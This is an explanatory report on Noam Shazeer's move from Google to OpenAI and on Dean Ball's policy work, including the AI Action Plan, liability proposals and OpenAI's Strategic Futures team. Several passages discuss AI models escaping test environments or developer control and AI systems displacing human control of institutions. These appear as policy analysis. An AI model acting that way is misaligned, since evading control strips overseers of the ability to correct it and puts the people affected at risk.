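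GPT-6 Astra debuted on 3 September, eleven weeks after the news of Shazeer's move. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's executives said the model might mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that equals human capabilities. The company was already demonstrating the model to customers in late August, according to a TIME article quoted in *GPT-6*, an online tracker of the model's development. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes the model to "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Reinforcement learning here means further training that rewards the model for good results.

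Some of Astra's gains are in speed, but these alone don't show that Shazeer contributed. In simulated computer tasks, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models. A model can finish sooner because it takes fewer steps, because each step runs faster, or because the surrounding software has improved. The announcement does not attribute the gain to a change in architecture.

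An idea for a new architecture must go through several stages before it reaches users. A researcher first tries it on a small model, which may take only a day. The team then repeats the test on larger and larger models, because an improvement often disappears as the model grows. They also check that the idea works with other recent changes. Engineers have to make it run efficiently on thousands of chips. Only then can it go into a full pretraining run, followed by further training and safety testing.

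Mikhail Parakhin, who had run Microsoft's Bing search engine, wrote in August 2024 that training a much larger model takes at least six months. If that held for Astra, its training began by early March, more than three months before OpenAI told its staff about hiring Shazeer. Two of Shazeer's earlier ideas took longer than six months to reach Google's large model PaLM. He published multi-query attention in 2019 and SwiGLU in 2020, and PaLM, which used both, appeared in 2022.

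Changes to how a finished model runs can arrive much sooner, because developers can convert an existing model to use a smaller key-value cache without retraining it from scratch. Shazeer could therefore have saved OpenAI money by December without anyone outside the company noticing. OpenAI does not publish its architectures, so even a successful new design might never be publicly credited to him.

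Google's results do not yet show how much it lost when Shazeer left. It was still among the labs with the strongest public models at the end of 2026, but any Gemini model released in the months after June probably drew on pretraining work he had helped to lead. Any damage from his departure would show up in later generations, where it would be hard to separate from the effects of other changes.

### How much is one researcher worth?

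The best argument for paying Shazeer a great deal is that his judgment could improve decisions that a lab can make only a few times. Axios wrote that the most coveted researchers bring judgment about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments, neither of which a competitor can get from papers or code. Shazeer said on the podcast that with a small model he can have an idea in the morning and see early results the same day. He described the largest training runs as experiments with a sample of one, after which a group of people has to work out which changes helped and which did harm. A wrong choice at that scale can waste months of computing time, so someone who guesses right slightly more often is worth a lot.

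The history of the transformer partly supports this. Shazeer's co-author Jakob Uszkoreit has said that mechanisms such as attention need very careful implementation, often by a few experienced "magicians", before they show any sign of working. Shazeer wrote his own version of the team's code, and it worked much better. But in 2017 the models were small enough to train in days, and one person could understand and rewrite the whole system. Building a frontier model in 2026 takes a large organisation, and even an excellent idea needs many other people to test it and make it run.

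Shazeer could also save OpenAI money every time someone uses one of its models. If a lab spends $10 billion a year on inference, a better design that cuts that by 5% saves $500 million a year. The handling of stored data matters a lot, judging by OpenAI's prices. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it charged $5 per million input tokens, but $0.50 per million for tokens already in its cache.

Shazeer's contribution may be smaller than the whole saving, because OpenAI's other researchers might have found the same design later. In this example, his contribution is worth $250 million if they would have needed six more months, which is still enough to justify very high pay, but almost nothing if they would have found it in the same month. Several people also often share the credit for a design, as with multi-query attention, which most labs adopted in a version by other Google researchers.

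Any lab can copy Shazeer's published designs. The rest of what he knows comes mainly from his two years on Gemini, and trade-secret law restricts how much of it he can use. California voids almost all non-compete agreements, so Google had little power to stop an employee there from joining a rival. It could still sue if a former employee used or disclosed confidential information, such as an unreleased design or the results of failed experiments.

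Trade secret lawsuits can be expensive. In *Waymo v. Uber*, Google's sister company Waymo sued over files that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had taken before he left, and Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Shazeer is free to use his general skill and experience. But a researcher who takes no files still remembers what failed, and it is difficult to separate a former employer's secrets from good judgment. The law therefore restricts some of the most valuable knowledge he could bring.

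AI systems may also reduce the value of any human researcher. Palazzolo (2026) reported in The Information in July that Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, preferred GPT-5.6 to a human research intern for most tasks. Altman had said in October 2025 that OpenAI would have an automated research intern by September 2026. In the short run, these systems could make Shazeer more valuable, because a person with good ideas can test many more of them when AI writes the code and runs the experiments. That advantage lasts only while people choose experiments better than the models do. If OpenAI expects that period to be short, it has a reason to pay a lot for him now, but not to expect decades of benefit.

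### The other moves of May and June

A famous researcher may also attract others. Axios wrote that one or two key hires can spur further hiring, and that a major departure can lead to more. The moves of mid-2026 only weakly support this. John Jumper announced he was leaving Google DeepMind in the same week, but he went to Anthropic and had probably decided before he heard Shazeer's news. Reporters in June named no Google colleague who had followed Shazeer to OpenAI.

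Anthropic had made a comparable hire in May, when OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joined. He was to build a team that uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to speed up pretraining research, according to The State of AI's *Google's Noam Shazeer Defects to OpenAI* (2026), which cites CNBC. The Decoder ranked his move alongside Shazeer's as the year's biggest talent story. The hires suggest different approaches, since Karpathy's team was to work on automating research, while OpenAI put Shazeer in charge of one part of it.

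Barret Zoph had returned to OpenAI from the startup Thinking Machines only that year, and Axios described his second departure as unexplained. He too had worked on mixture of experts, so OpenAI gained one specialist in that design the same month it lost another. Of these four well-known researchers, Anthropic gained two, Google lost two, and OpenAI gained one and lost one. This count leaves out hundreds of less famous people and weights a chemistry laureate and a model architect equally, but it does show that OpenAI was not pulling ahead of Anthropic in recruitment that summer, even if it had made the most celebrated hire.

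### Lawsuits and internal disputes

Shazeer's time at Character.AI publicly associated him with harm to children. Early in 2026 the company agreed to settle several lawsuits in which families linked its chatbots to teenagers' suicides and mental-health crises, 龙 reported. In one of them, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company, Shazeer, De Freitas and Google in Florida in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. He had died that February, while Shazeer was still chief executive.

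A settlement is not a finding of fault, and OpenAI had no part in the events. OpenAI mainly risks its reputation, because it also runs a chatbot that many teenagers use. Shazeer's new job is research on model design, and none of the announcements gave him responsibility for products or for protecting minors.

He had also quarrelled with colleagues at Google. In spring 2025 he replied to an internal forum post about supporting transgender and nonbinary staff. "I do not believe that humans have an attribute called gender," he wrote, according to Varnham O'Regan and Woo, in The Information's *Google's $2.7 Billion AI Hire Tests Company's Speech Limits With Inflammatory Posts*. He also argued with staff about the war in Gaza and reportedly accused some who had raised concerns about it of antisemitism. Google deleted some of his posts.

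These disputes may weaken the claim that he will draw other researchers to OpenAI, since some people who admire his papers may not want to work with him. They have no bearing on his technical ability.

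## What had Ball done and argued before he joined?

Dean Ball had spent most of his career at think tanks and only about four months in the White House, where he drafted most of the AI Action Plan. He set out his ideas in his newsletter, a 2025 paper and a draft federal law. Many of these ideas suited OpenAI, but he also wanted the law to make large labs publish their safety rules, and in March 2026 he condemned the administration's treatment of Anthropic.

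### Career before OpenAI

Ball graduated in history from Hamilton College in 2014. According to his website, he then worked on state and local policy at the Manhattan Institute (a free-market think tank in New York), ran a foundation dedicated to President Calvin Coolidge, and managed a research programme on state and local government at Stanford's Hoover Institution. He began writing about AI at the Mercatus Center. By April 2025 he also had posts at the Foundation for American Innovation and at Fathom, a non-profit that explores private governance of AI.

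Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in mid-April 2025. The office advises the president but controls no budget and cannot give orders to other agencies. Soon after leaving, he said in a Statecraft interview, *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, that he had gained influence there by being useful in meetings and visiting the agencies in person.

The administration published the plan on 23 July, and Ball announced his departure 19 days later, Dille reported in the trade publication MeriTalk. Ball told Statecraft that the next stage needed people who knew how the agencies worked, which was not his strength. He had also concluded that the White House was a poor place to develop new ideas.

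Ball returned to the Foundation for American Innovation as a senior fellow. He also took a visiting fellowship at the conservative Heritage Foundation, co-taught a course on frontier AI governance at Yale Law School, and advised METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

### The AI Action Plan

In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to write a plan to keep the United States dominant in AI. The result, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), has three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It consists of recommendations that federal agencies could carry out with their existing powers and money, and it places no direct legal duties on AI companies.

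The plan gave the main role in evaluating models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. CAISI was to work with frontier labs to test their models for risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to examine Chinese models for censorship and security flaws. The plan encouraged open-weight models but left each developer to decide whether to release its models' weights.

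The section on state laws is more cautious than its reputation suggests. It directed agencies to limit a state's AI funding if the state's rules might make that funding less effective, but not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". It did not define "prudent". Vivek Chilukuri of the think tank CNAS, writing in its *Noteworthy* (2025), saw the funding rule as a substitute for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Congress had just dropped. He thought the rule's force would depend on how much federal money officials chose to call "AI-related".

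The infrastructure pillar proposed quicker environmental permits for data centres and the use of federal land. The administration also wanted to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software. To keep advanced chips from adversaries, it proposed imposing new controls on parts for chipmaking machines and exploring ways to verify where chips are, according to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan did not settle which chips American companies could sell to China.

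The fullest public check on progress is the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which divides the plan into 103 recommendations. By 27 August 2026, the administration had completed seven, partly carried out 54 and begun work on nine. The think tank could not verify any progress on the other 33 from public records. It counted a recommendation as completed once an agency had produced the required document or programme, regardless of its results.

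| Area | Main recommendation | Progress by late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | CAISI tests frontier models with their developers and examines Chinese models | CAISI had published evaluations of several Chinese models |
| Open-weight models | Give academics and startups better access to computing power | A national programme had supported over 600 research teams, but the government had not created the proposed market in computing power |
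| State laws | Take a state's AI rules into account when awarding AI funding | An executive order linked grants to state AI laws, and the Justice Department formed a task force to challenge such laws |
| Data centres | Speed up permits and offer federal land | Two projects had entered a faster permitting process and agencies had chosen sites, but no data centre built under the plan was complete |
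| Exports | Promote packages of American AI technology | The Commerce Department had received 78 applications but had not named any winning packages |

The administration had also begun to depart from the plan. Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's handling of security vulnerabilities had "veered" from it. The export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 were one departure, since the plan had recommended testing frontier models in partnership with the labs.

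### How much of the plan was Ball's?

Ball wrote most of the plan, but other people set its purpose and had the final say. In January, almost three months before he arrived, the White House gave his office the job of drafting it. Ball told Statecraft that he "personally held the pen" for the vast majority of the process. In government, the person who holds the pen decides what to do when two agencies ask for incompatible changes.

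By late April, about two weeks after Ball started, the draft was already about 75% similar to the published version. He explained that he had done most of the research before joining the government. It is unclear how much text he took over from colleagues. The office had also received more than 10,000 public comments, and he found some very useful, especially those on electricity for data centres.

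Ball spent the next two and a half months getting agencies to agree. He sent each agency only the sections that concerned it, partly to prevent leaks, and ran 20 to 40 of these negotiations at once. He also used AI to simulate agencies' objections so he could prepare answers.

Some of the choices in the plan were clearly his. He played down the use of federal land for data centres because he doubted that a lack of land was holding back construction, and he disliked the idea of the government as a landlord. He left out a section on agriculture because he did not have enough proposals he believed in. The plan did not include everything he wanted on chips. After leaving, he said that a worldwide licensing rule could make sense if it kept most AI computing power in the United States. He had not put that in the plan because the Commerce Department writes its own export rules.

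Ball's own description of his role, "primary staff drafter" of the plan, fits best. The president had already set the goal of American dominance, and Ball did not sign the plan's introduction. Three senior officials did: Michael Kratsios, who ran Ball's office; David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI; and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. "Co-author" is accurate but understates how much Ball wrote. Republic World called him the plan's "primary author and architect". "Primary author" is fair, but "architect" credits him with decisions that belonged to the president and his senior officials.

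*Dean Ball*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence in government, also calls him the "primary architect" of two executive orders that accompanied the plan. One sped up permits for data centres, and the other created the export programme. Ball has said his office handled the orders' passage through the agencies, but there is much less public evidence about who wrote them than about who wrote the plan.

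### Private certification in return for limited liability

Ball made his most original proposal just before he entered government. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that government-licensed private organisations should set safety standards for frontier labs and check that labs meet them. Labs that joined would get protection from some lawsuits. Ball took much of the idea from a paper on "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

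The scheme would work as follows:

1. A state legislature or Congress creates a commission, which licenses several private certifiers that are independent of the industry.
2. A lab may choose a certifier, meet its security and safety standards, and submit to an audit every year.
3. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the lab's models cannot sue the lab in tort, the branch of law under which victims claim compensation for injury or loss.
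4. The lab loses this protection if its certifier finds that it has broken the rules, or if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
5. If a certifier is negligent, the commission can revoke its licence, and every lab it has certified loses protection.

If a criminal used a certified lab's model to defraud a pensioner, the pensioner could sue the criminal but not the lab. The lab would still be liable if the model escaped from its test environment and committed the fraud itself. The lab would also still have to obey other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection. The paper's offer was considerably narrower than the one in Ball's earlier version in Hyperdimensional, which would have protected certified labs from all tort claims in the state.

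Ball's argument for limiting liability starts with how American law treats other basic technologies. A person who loses money to telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company. Courts usually ask whether a company could reasonably have foreseen a harm, and AI has an even wider range of uses. Ball argued that if a machine can do most of what a human mind can do, almost any misuse is foreseeable, and its maker could be liable for almost anything.

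He also thought the courts would make poor regulators. Judges and juries would have to settle technical questions on which experts disagree, in whatever order the cases arrived. Victims would tend to sue the richest company involved, even if another was more to blame. And only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims. In the newsletter version he added that liability can discourage openness, because a lab that discovers an unlikely but serious danger may keep quiet so it can later claim nobody could have foreseen the harm.

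Ball's scheme would cover whole companies instead of individual models. Earlier proposals had applied to models above some fixed size or cost, but advanced models soon become ordinary, and labs update their models constantly. Ball's scheme would cover a company's internal use of AI and its research practices as well as the products it sells.

### Objections to the proposal

Labs might all choose the most lenient certifier. Ball's answer was the collective penalty in the fifth step, which gives each lab a reason to avoid a careless certifier. The penalty would work best with many labs and several certifiers. But there are only a few frontier labs, and if most of them used the same certifier, revoking its licence would remove protection from most of the industry. A commission might hesitate to do that, and the penalty would deter labs less because they would know this.

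A reader of the newsletter objected that labs need an incentive to achieve good outcomes, not just to follow procedures. A lab that may have to pay for disasters will look for dangers that no auditor has thought of. In his reply in Hyperdimensional, Ball suggested weakening the protection for very large harms. A court would then presume that the lab had taken reasonable care, but victims could try to prove otherwise. The paper gives $500 million in property damage as a possible threshold. This largely answers the objection, but in the cases where the most money is at stake, it also brings back the juries and uncertainty that Ball wanted to avoid.

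The legal research institute LawAI published a blog post making the opposite case, that liability works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to decide in advance which risks are acceptable, while a court waits for an actual injury and awards damages that grow with the harm. This is an advantage while experts disagree so widely, but it helps less in a catastrophe, when the damages could exceed everything the company owns.

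Another reader doubted that any existing safety assessment was good enough to certify a lab. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht agreed with the overall vision but saw limits to it for AI that transforms society and in settings dominated by national security. Ball acknowledged that certifiers would need staff from the industry they judged, some of whom might own shares in it. He suggested making these staff sell their shares and capping the proportion of staff from industry.

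### SB 1047, SB 53 and federal pre-emption

Ball first became prominent in AI policy as an opponent of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests of the largest models and made developers liable for some of the harm those models caused. In an email that Marginal Revolution published as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), he wrote that the bill seemed designed to satisfy a small group of people who thought the spread of AI could threaten humanity's existence. Developers would have had to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that their models had no hazardous capabilities, and he argued that nobody can guarantee this for a general-purpose tool. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

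Ball took the dangers much more seriously a year later. In the email he had dismissed models that commit crimes on their own and escape from data centres as "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". In his 2025 paper he used an escaped model as an example of something a lab should be liable for. He still opposed SB 1047, but he now mainly objected to leaving the technical judgments to courts.

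SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, is narrower. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), Ball's draft of a federal law, covers many of the same subjects. It would have required any company that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years to publish a safety framework. The framework would have had to explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what would make it stop training or releasing a model, and how it controls its internal use of AI. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk included a model evading its developer's control.

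Companies with at least 25 million monthly US users and products that children might use would also have had to publish a detailed description of how they want their models to behave. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, would have enforced both duties.

Ball wanted these rules to be federal, and the draft would have overridden some state laws. For three years, states could not have imposed new duties on how developers build, train, test or release models in the areas of pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health. States would have kept their general laws and their power to regulate how people use AI. The draft was far narrower than the ten-year ban that Congress had rejected. But the disclosure category included safety assessments, so the draft might have replaced parts of SB 53 with similar federal duties.

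The draft partly conflicts with the private-governance paper. The draft's opening section describes tort law as better suited to AI than fixed regulations or licensing, although Ball had argued a few months earlier that tort law was a poor way to govern frontier development. The paper did accept ordinary lawsuits over many uses of AI, and it was also critical of centralised regulation. But the draft omits the paper's proposed protection from liability for certified labs, either because Ball had changed his mind or because it was the part least likely to pass.

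### The dispute over Anthropic

In early 2026 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, fell out with Anthropic over the limits the company placed on military use of its models. The department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company received the formal letter on 4 March. Its chief executive replied the next day in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the designation was not legally sound and that the company would challenge it in court. He added that the designation applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

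Ball had already condemned the department's action in "Clawed", an essay published in his newsletter on 2 March. Gizmodo's *'Corporate Murder'* reported that he used that phrase and called the episode a "death rattle of the old republic". After the formal designation proved narrower than the original threat, he warned against describing this as the government "backing down", according to Zvi's *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*.

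This was strong criticism of an administration that had employed Ball seven months earlier, but it was consistent with his earlier work. His private-governance paper proposed keeping the commission's powers narrow to prevent political interference, and he had long worried about uncertainty over how the law would treat AI companies.

### Where Ball's views suited OpenAI

OpenAI and Ball had both opposed SB 1047. Ball had also repeatedly supported pre-emption of state AI laws, which Revolving Door Project notes was one of OpenAI's main lobbying priorities. His liability proposal would have been especially valuable to OpenAI because its many users expose it to a lot of misuse. OpenAI also needed the data centres that the Action Plan was meant to speed up.

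Other positions were less convenient for OpenAI. The Action Plan's support for open-weight models helps companies that compete with OpenAI's closed models. Ball's draft law would have turned OpenAI's voluntary safety commitments into duties that a federal agency could enforce. The added burden might have been small, because the company already published a safety framework and a description of how its models should behave. Ball's private-governance scheme would have opened OpenAI's internal research practices to outside auditors.

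Ball's defence of Anthropic helped OpenAI's closest rival in the short term. But any frontier lab could face a similar dispute, so OpenAI also had an interest in limits on how the government may punish labs.

Ball attacked SB 1047 more than two years before he took the job, and most of the measures that suited OpenAI would also have helped its American competitors. The overlap between his views and OpenAI's therefore does not show that he adopted them to please the company. OpenAI hired someone who already agreed with it on liability and state laws and who had publicly criticised a former employer.

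### Ball's reasons for joining a lab

When Ball announced the job, he explained it in Hyperdimensional through three ideas that had guided his writing. The first was that frontier labs are a new kind of institution and will need new arrangements with government and the rest of society. This is why his 2025 paper proposed rules for whole companies and a new type of organisation to check them.

He also believed that AI would be a tool of governance. Certifiers might use it to write new tests or to monitor labs continuously, which no inspectorate could afford to do by hand. He wanted several certifiers to compete because nobody yet knew which of these methods would work. His simulated negotiations with federal agencies were a small example of using AI for governance.

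Ball later added a third idea, that much of AI governance will happen inside the labs. His own draft law, for example, would have required each company to set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explain what it would do when a model reached them. Under a law like that, much depends on the people inside the lab who decide on the thresholds and responses. Ball said he was describing his own career, and that he thought good policy work was also possible from outside a lab.

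## What does the Strategic Futures team do, and how independent is it?

The Strategic Futures team advises OpenAI on frontier AI policy and publishes essays about how society should adapt to advanced AI. When Ball announced the team, he did not mention any formal power over the company's decisions. He can publish his own writing without OpenAI's approval, and within two weeks of starting he was in a public quarrel over Chinese open-weight models. The team's influence inside the company is harder to judge because little of its internal work is public.

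### Mandate, staff and authority

The team works on four subjects: catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement, jobs, and labs' relations with government and society. Each could require a new law, a change in OpenAI's own rules, or both. On recursive self-improvement, for example, the team might propose that labs tell the government how much of their research is done by AI systems. It might also advise OpenAI on when its automated research should stop for human review.

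In June, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that his team would work with colleagues including technical researchers, lawyers, senior executives, policy staff from the National Security and Global Affairs teams, and the Preparedness team, which tests OpenAI's models for dangerous capabilities. He thought the technical staff were especially important because they could show his team which risks were emerging and where the technology was heading.

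OpenAI had already covered some of these subjects in a public policy agenda published on 3 June, two weeks before the news of Ball's hiring (OpenAI, 2026). The agenda had sections on the safety of frontier models and on workers' transition to a changed economy. The new team could spend more time on longer-term questions and consider legislation and the company's internal rules together.

Ball described the team's job as "shaping" policy and did not mention a budget, a vote or a veto. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal safety group makes recommendations and senior executives decide whether to release a model. A board committee oversees them and can delay a release. Ball's team can try to persuade all of these people, much as he had to persuade federal agencies when he worked at the White House.

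Ball hoped to build a "heterodox team" and did not require experience in machine learning or AI policy. By August the team had a blog, which Ball launched on behalf of "a small team" in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), without naming its other members. He expected the team's research to draw on economics, law, history and machine learning, and to require a lot of forecasting.

### Earlier teams at OpenAI

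OpenAI has created several teams to work on the long-term consequences of AI and later closed them. It founded the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

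The AGI Readiness team, whose brief was closer to Ball's, advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for AI as capable as people. Its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and its members moved to other teams. He left partly because OpenAI had become so prominent that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he thought important. Another team, Mission Alignment, lasted from September 2024 until February 2026. OpenAI then reassigned the team's staff and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title "chief futurist", which is similar to Ball's.

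The three teams did different work and ended in different circumstances, so their closures are only weak evidence about how long Strategic Futures will last. Leike's problem is unlikely to recur because a policy team needs little computing power. Brundage's problem could recur, but Ball negotiated terms that address it, at least for his own writing.

### Why Ball fears concentrated power

Ball launched the blog on 20 August with a single question for the team: "how should free society be restructured to preserve individual rights and agency" as AI transforms the world? He called the danger concentration of power, and Ball considered it the largest and most serious long-run risk from AI, as well as the hardest to think through. His argument runs as follows:

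1. Governments depend on force, and until now force has required soldiers, police and officials who are willing to obey.
2. Governments pay these people with taxes on what the population earns and produces.
3. Rulers have therefore needed the cooperation of a great many people, who could bargain for rights in return.
4. Autonomous machines may soon be able to replace soldiers and police, and AI may replace much of the bureaucracy. The output of data centres could provide the revenue.
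5. Rulers might then have no need to bargain with the population, even if elections continued and constitutions stayed in force.

This can happen without anyone seizing power. Each government could automate its army or tax office for ordinary reasons, such as cost, and people would gradually lose their influence. Jan Kulveit and colleagues had made a similar argument in January 2025 in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which also covered culture and the economy.

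Evidence from oil-rich countries partly supports the link Ball draws between taxation and bargaining power. Their governments can pay for soldiers and officials without taxing most people's work, and political scientists have found that oil wealth tends to help authoritarian governments survive. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Strong institutions may survive a new source of revenue if they are in place before it arrives, which is a good reason to work on them early.

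The third step is weaker as a general account of history. Slave owners and feudal lords also depended on other people's labour, and they took it by force. People gain rights from being needed only if they can refuse to cooperate, so a government could take away their influence without automating anything. Ball's argument is best read as a claim about societies that are already free, where mass cooperation is one of several protections.

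A government that ran on AI would still depend on the companies that own the data centres, the makers of the chips and the engineers who maintain the models. Rulers would probably bargain with far fewer people, including those at frontier labs. Ball wrote that no single company or oligopoly should control the economy or "the basic architecture of human society". He did not discuss what that would mean for OpenAI, which stands to gain a great deal of power if his forecast is right.

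Ball proposed to balance power rather than spread it as widely as possible. He took his model from the founders of the United States, who borrowed the idea of bodies holding one another in orbit from Newton's physics. A solar system has a large sun and many smaller bodies, and it stays stable because their forces balance. The political equivalent is to set ambitious people and institutions against one another so that none can dominate the rest.

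By this standard, society can fail in two ways. In one, any malicious person can easily harm thousands or millions of others. In the other, individuals lack broad access to AI and control over how they use it. Ball listed six principles for finding a balance, and called the list incomplete:

- People should keep their autonomy and opportunities in using AI, even at some cost to security and economic growth.
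- People who misuse the technology should be responsible for what they do with it.
- A small category of serious risks requires collective action, which should be as narrow and modest as possible.
- Where possible, the law should help individuals and small organisations and avoid centralising power.
- Human institutions should keep the leading role in world affairs, even if they change in ways that seem alien today.
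- When an AI system takes a high-stakes action that affects bystanders' safety or property, it should be possible to trace the action to a responsible person or organisation. People should still be able to use AI anonymously in many settings.

Ball acknowledged that the principles are in tension with one another. The details of the last one will be hard to work out. For example, someone might anonymously ask an AI agent for investment advice and then tell it to trade, which puts other people's property at stake. A system could give each agent an identifier like a car's number plate, which the public can see but only certain authorities can match to an owner. That would work for models that run on a company's servers, but it would be much harder to enforce for open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can remove the identifier.

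The third principle leaves open the most important decision, which is what risks belong in the small category. Nearly everyone accepts collective action against some catastrophic risks, but people disagree about which ones, and Ball gave no test for this in August. The second principle is more familiar. Like his 2025 proposal to limit labs' liability, it puts responsibility on the user, and it would suit any company whose products many people misuse.

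Between June and August, the team's public focus moved from how a lab should govern itself towards how a free society should govern AI. Catastrophic risk had come first in Ball's original list of subjects, and he had given internal governance as his main reason for joining. The August post covered catastrophic risk more briefly and did not mention recursive self-improvement or OpenAI's internal rules. The June announcement had also listed the labour market as a subject in itself, but the August post discussed work mainly as a source of political influence. The team may have been working on internal rules privately, since a public blog is not the natural place to discuss them.

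### "The Silent Consensus"

Ball gave a lecture on the future of human institutions to Harvard's Government department in October, and adapted it into "The Silent Consensus" for the OpenAI blog in November. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) summarizes his argument. Ball said that many people in the AI industry expect AI to surpass human intelligence, and conclude that it will then be better than people at running companies and governments and will end up running them. He thought they accepted this because it seemed inevitable, whether or not they liked it.

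He rejected the conclusion on moral grounds, telling the audience, "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy." He also offered some evidence that people need not lose their place. He argued that if someone who held this view five or ten years ago had heard what AI can do today, they would have predicted far more unemployment and a much greater loss of human control over society than has occurred.

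Failed predictions are a good reason to doubt confident forecasts of rapid displacement, but they are less useful for judging what happens when AI becomes much more capable. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and methods. Similarly, employment could stay high for years while companies learn to use AI, and then fall. Ball's evidence is equally consistent with a slow transition and with a future in which people remain necessary.

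Chess is a discouraging precedent. After computers overtook the best human players in the late 1990s, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone for some years. Chess programs later became so strong that a human partner added little. Running a company or a government differs from chess because people also care about who holds power and whether they can remove that person. That gives society a reason to keep humans in charge even when a machine would make better decisions, but that reason does not protect a company from faster rivals.

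Competition is the hardest problem for Ball's position. If a company that lets AI make important decisions immediately is faster and cheaper than a rival that requires a manager to approve each one, and makes no more mistakes, it will take the rival's customers. The rival's managers may then have to give up human control even if they value it. According to The Harvard Crimson, Ball conceded that society might have to abandon many basic principles of liberalism if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones.

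A law could prevent this by requiring human control in every company, but countries without such a law might then gain an advantage, so the solution would need wide cooperation, perhaps between governments. In his August principles, Ball calls for as little collective action as possible and for human institutions to keep the leading role. If competitive pressure proves strong, society may have to choose between the two.

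The Harvard Crimson's report of the lecture gave a general direction but no detailed programme. Ball said the industry lacked "a positive vision for our institutional future" and urged his listeners to use AI to extend their own abilities. He said they could become "a man expanded", as opposed to a transhuman. He expected much of the governance of frontier AI to be "built in a state of crisis", as cyberattacks and other incidents became faster and more severe. In the published version of the lecture, Ball added that each dangerous new capability would prompt an urgent project to use it for defence before attackers could exploit it. These projects would overlap, leaving officials little time to think about where society should be going.

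In the August post, Ball warned that people could lose their political power because nobody would need their labour. In the October lecture, he argued that this was not inevitable, partly because AI had displaced fewer people than expected. The two positions are compatible, but the evidence in the lecture makes the danger look less immediate.

### Other writing and talks

The blog has also published essays by people it does not identify as members of Ball's team. Its index page, OpenAI's *Intelligence Age*, listed three posts by 10 November: the launch post, "The eternal complement" (1 October) and "The future of the firm" (28 October). Asirvatham and Mokski described their essay, "The future of the firm", as the second in a series on the next economy. They called the blog a platform for "independent voices", whereas Ball had introduced it as the blog of Strategic Futures.

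Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski, who work at OpenAI, wrote that they began managing teams there at 24. They added that this was less impressive "once you meet our teams", apparently because the teams are made up of AI agents. In their essay, they consider what happens when AI works under, beside and between people in a company. They ask whether companies will have more or less red tape, whether workers will have more say, whether companies will shrink or widen, and whether pay will become more unequal.

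Ball had raised the same subject in August. He compared AI to the railways, which grew too large for an owner to run personally and so helped create the modern corporation, with its layers of salaried managers. He thought nobody could plan a future balance of power without some idea of what companies and government agencies would look like. The essay by Asirvatham and Mokski therefore fits the team's programme, whether or not the team commissioned it.

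Ball has also continued to give interviews. He announced the job on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in an episode titled *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, which also covered export controls and state regulation. In September he discussed work, power and geopolitics with a Spanish publication in Berruezo (2026), *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*. He also suggested that dealing with another human being might one day become a luxury. The interview's headline contrasts with "Winning the Race", the title of the White House's AI Action Plan.

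### The terms of Ball's independence

Ball insisted on editorial freedom, which he described in Hyperdimensional as covering his newsletter, his X account and a book that Penguin Press is due to publish in 2027. Nobody at OpenAI may edit these or require him to submit them for approval, and he may publicly disagree with the company and its leaders. He also remains a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, which gives him a professional base outside OpenAI.

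There are exceptions. Ball may be unable to comment on lawsuits that involve OpenAI, especially if his job gives him inside knowledge of them. He also cannot discuss future products or other confidential plans. Almost any employer would insist on this, and Ball told his readers about it before he started.

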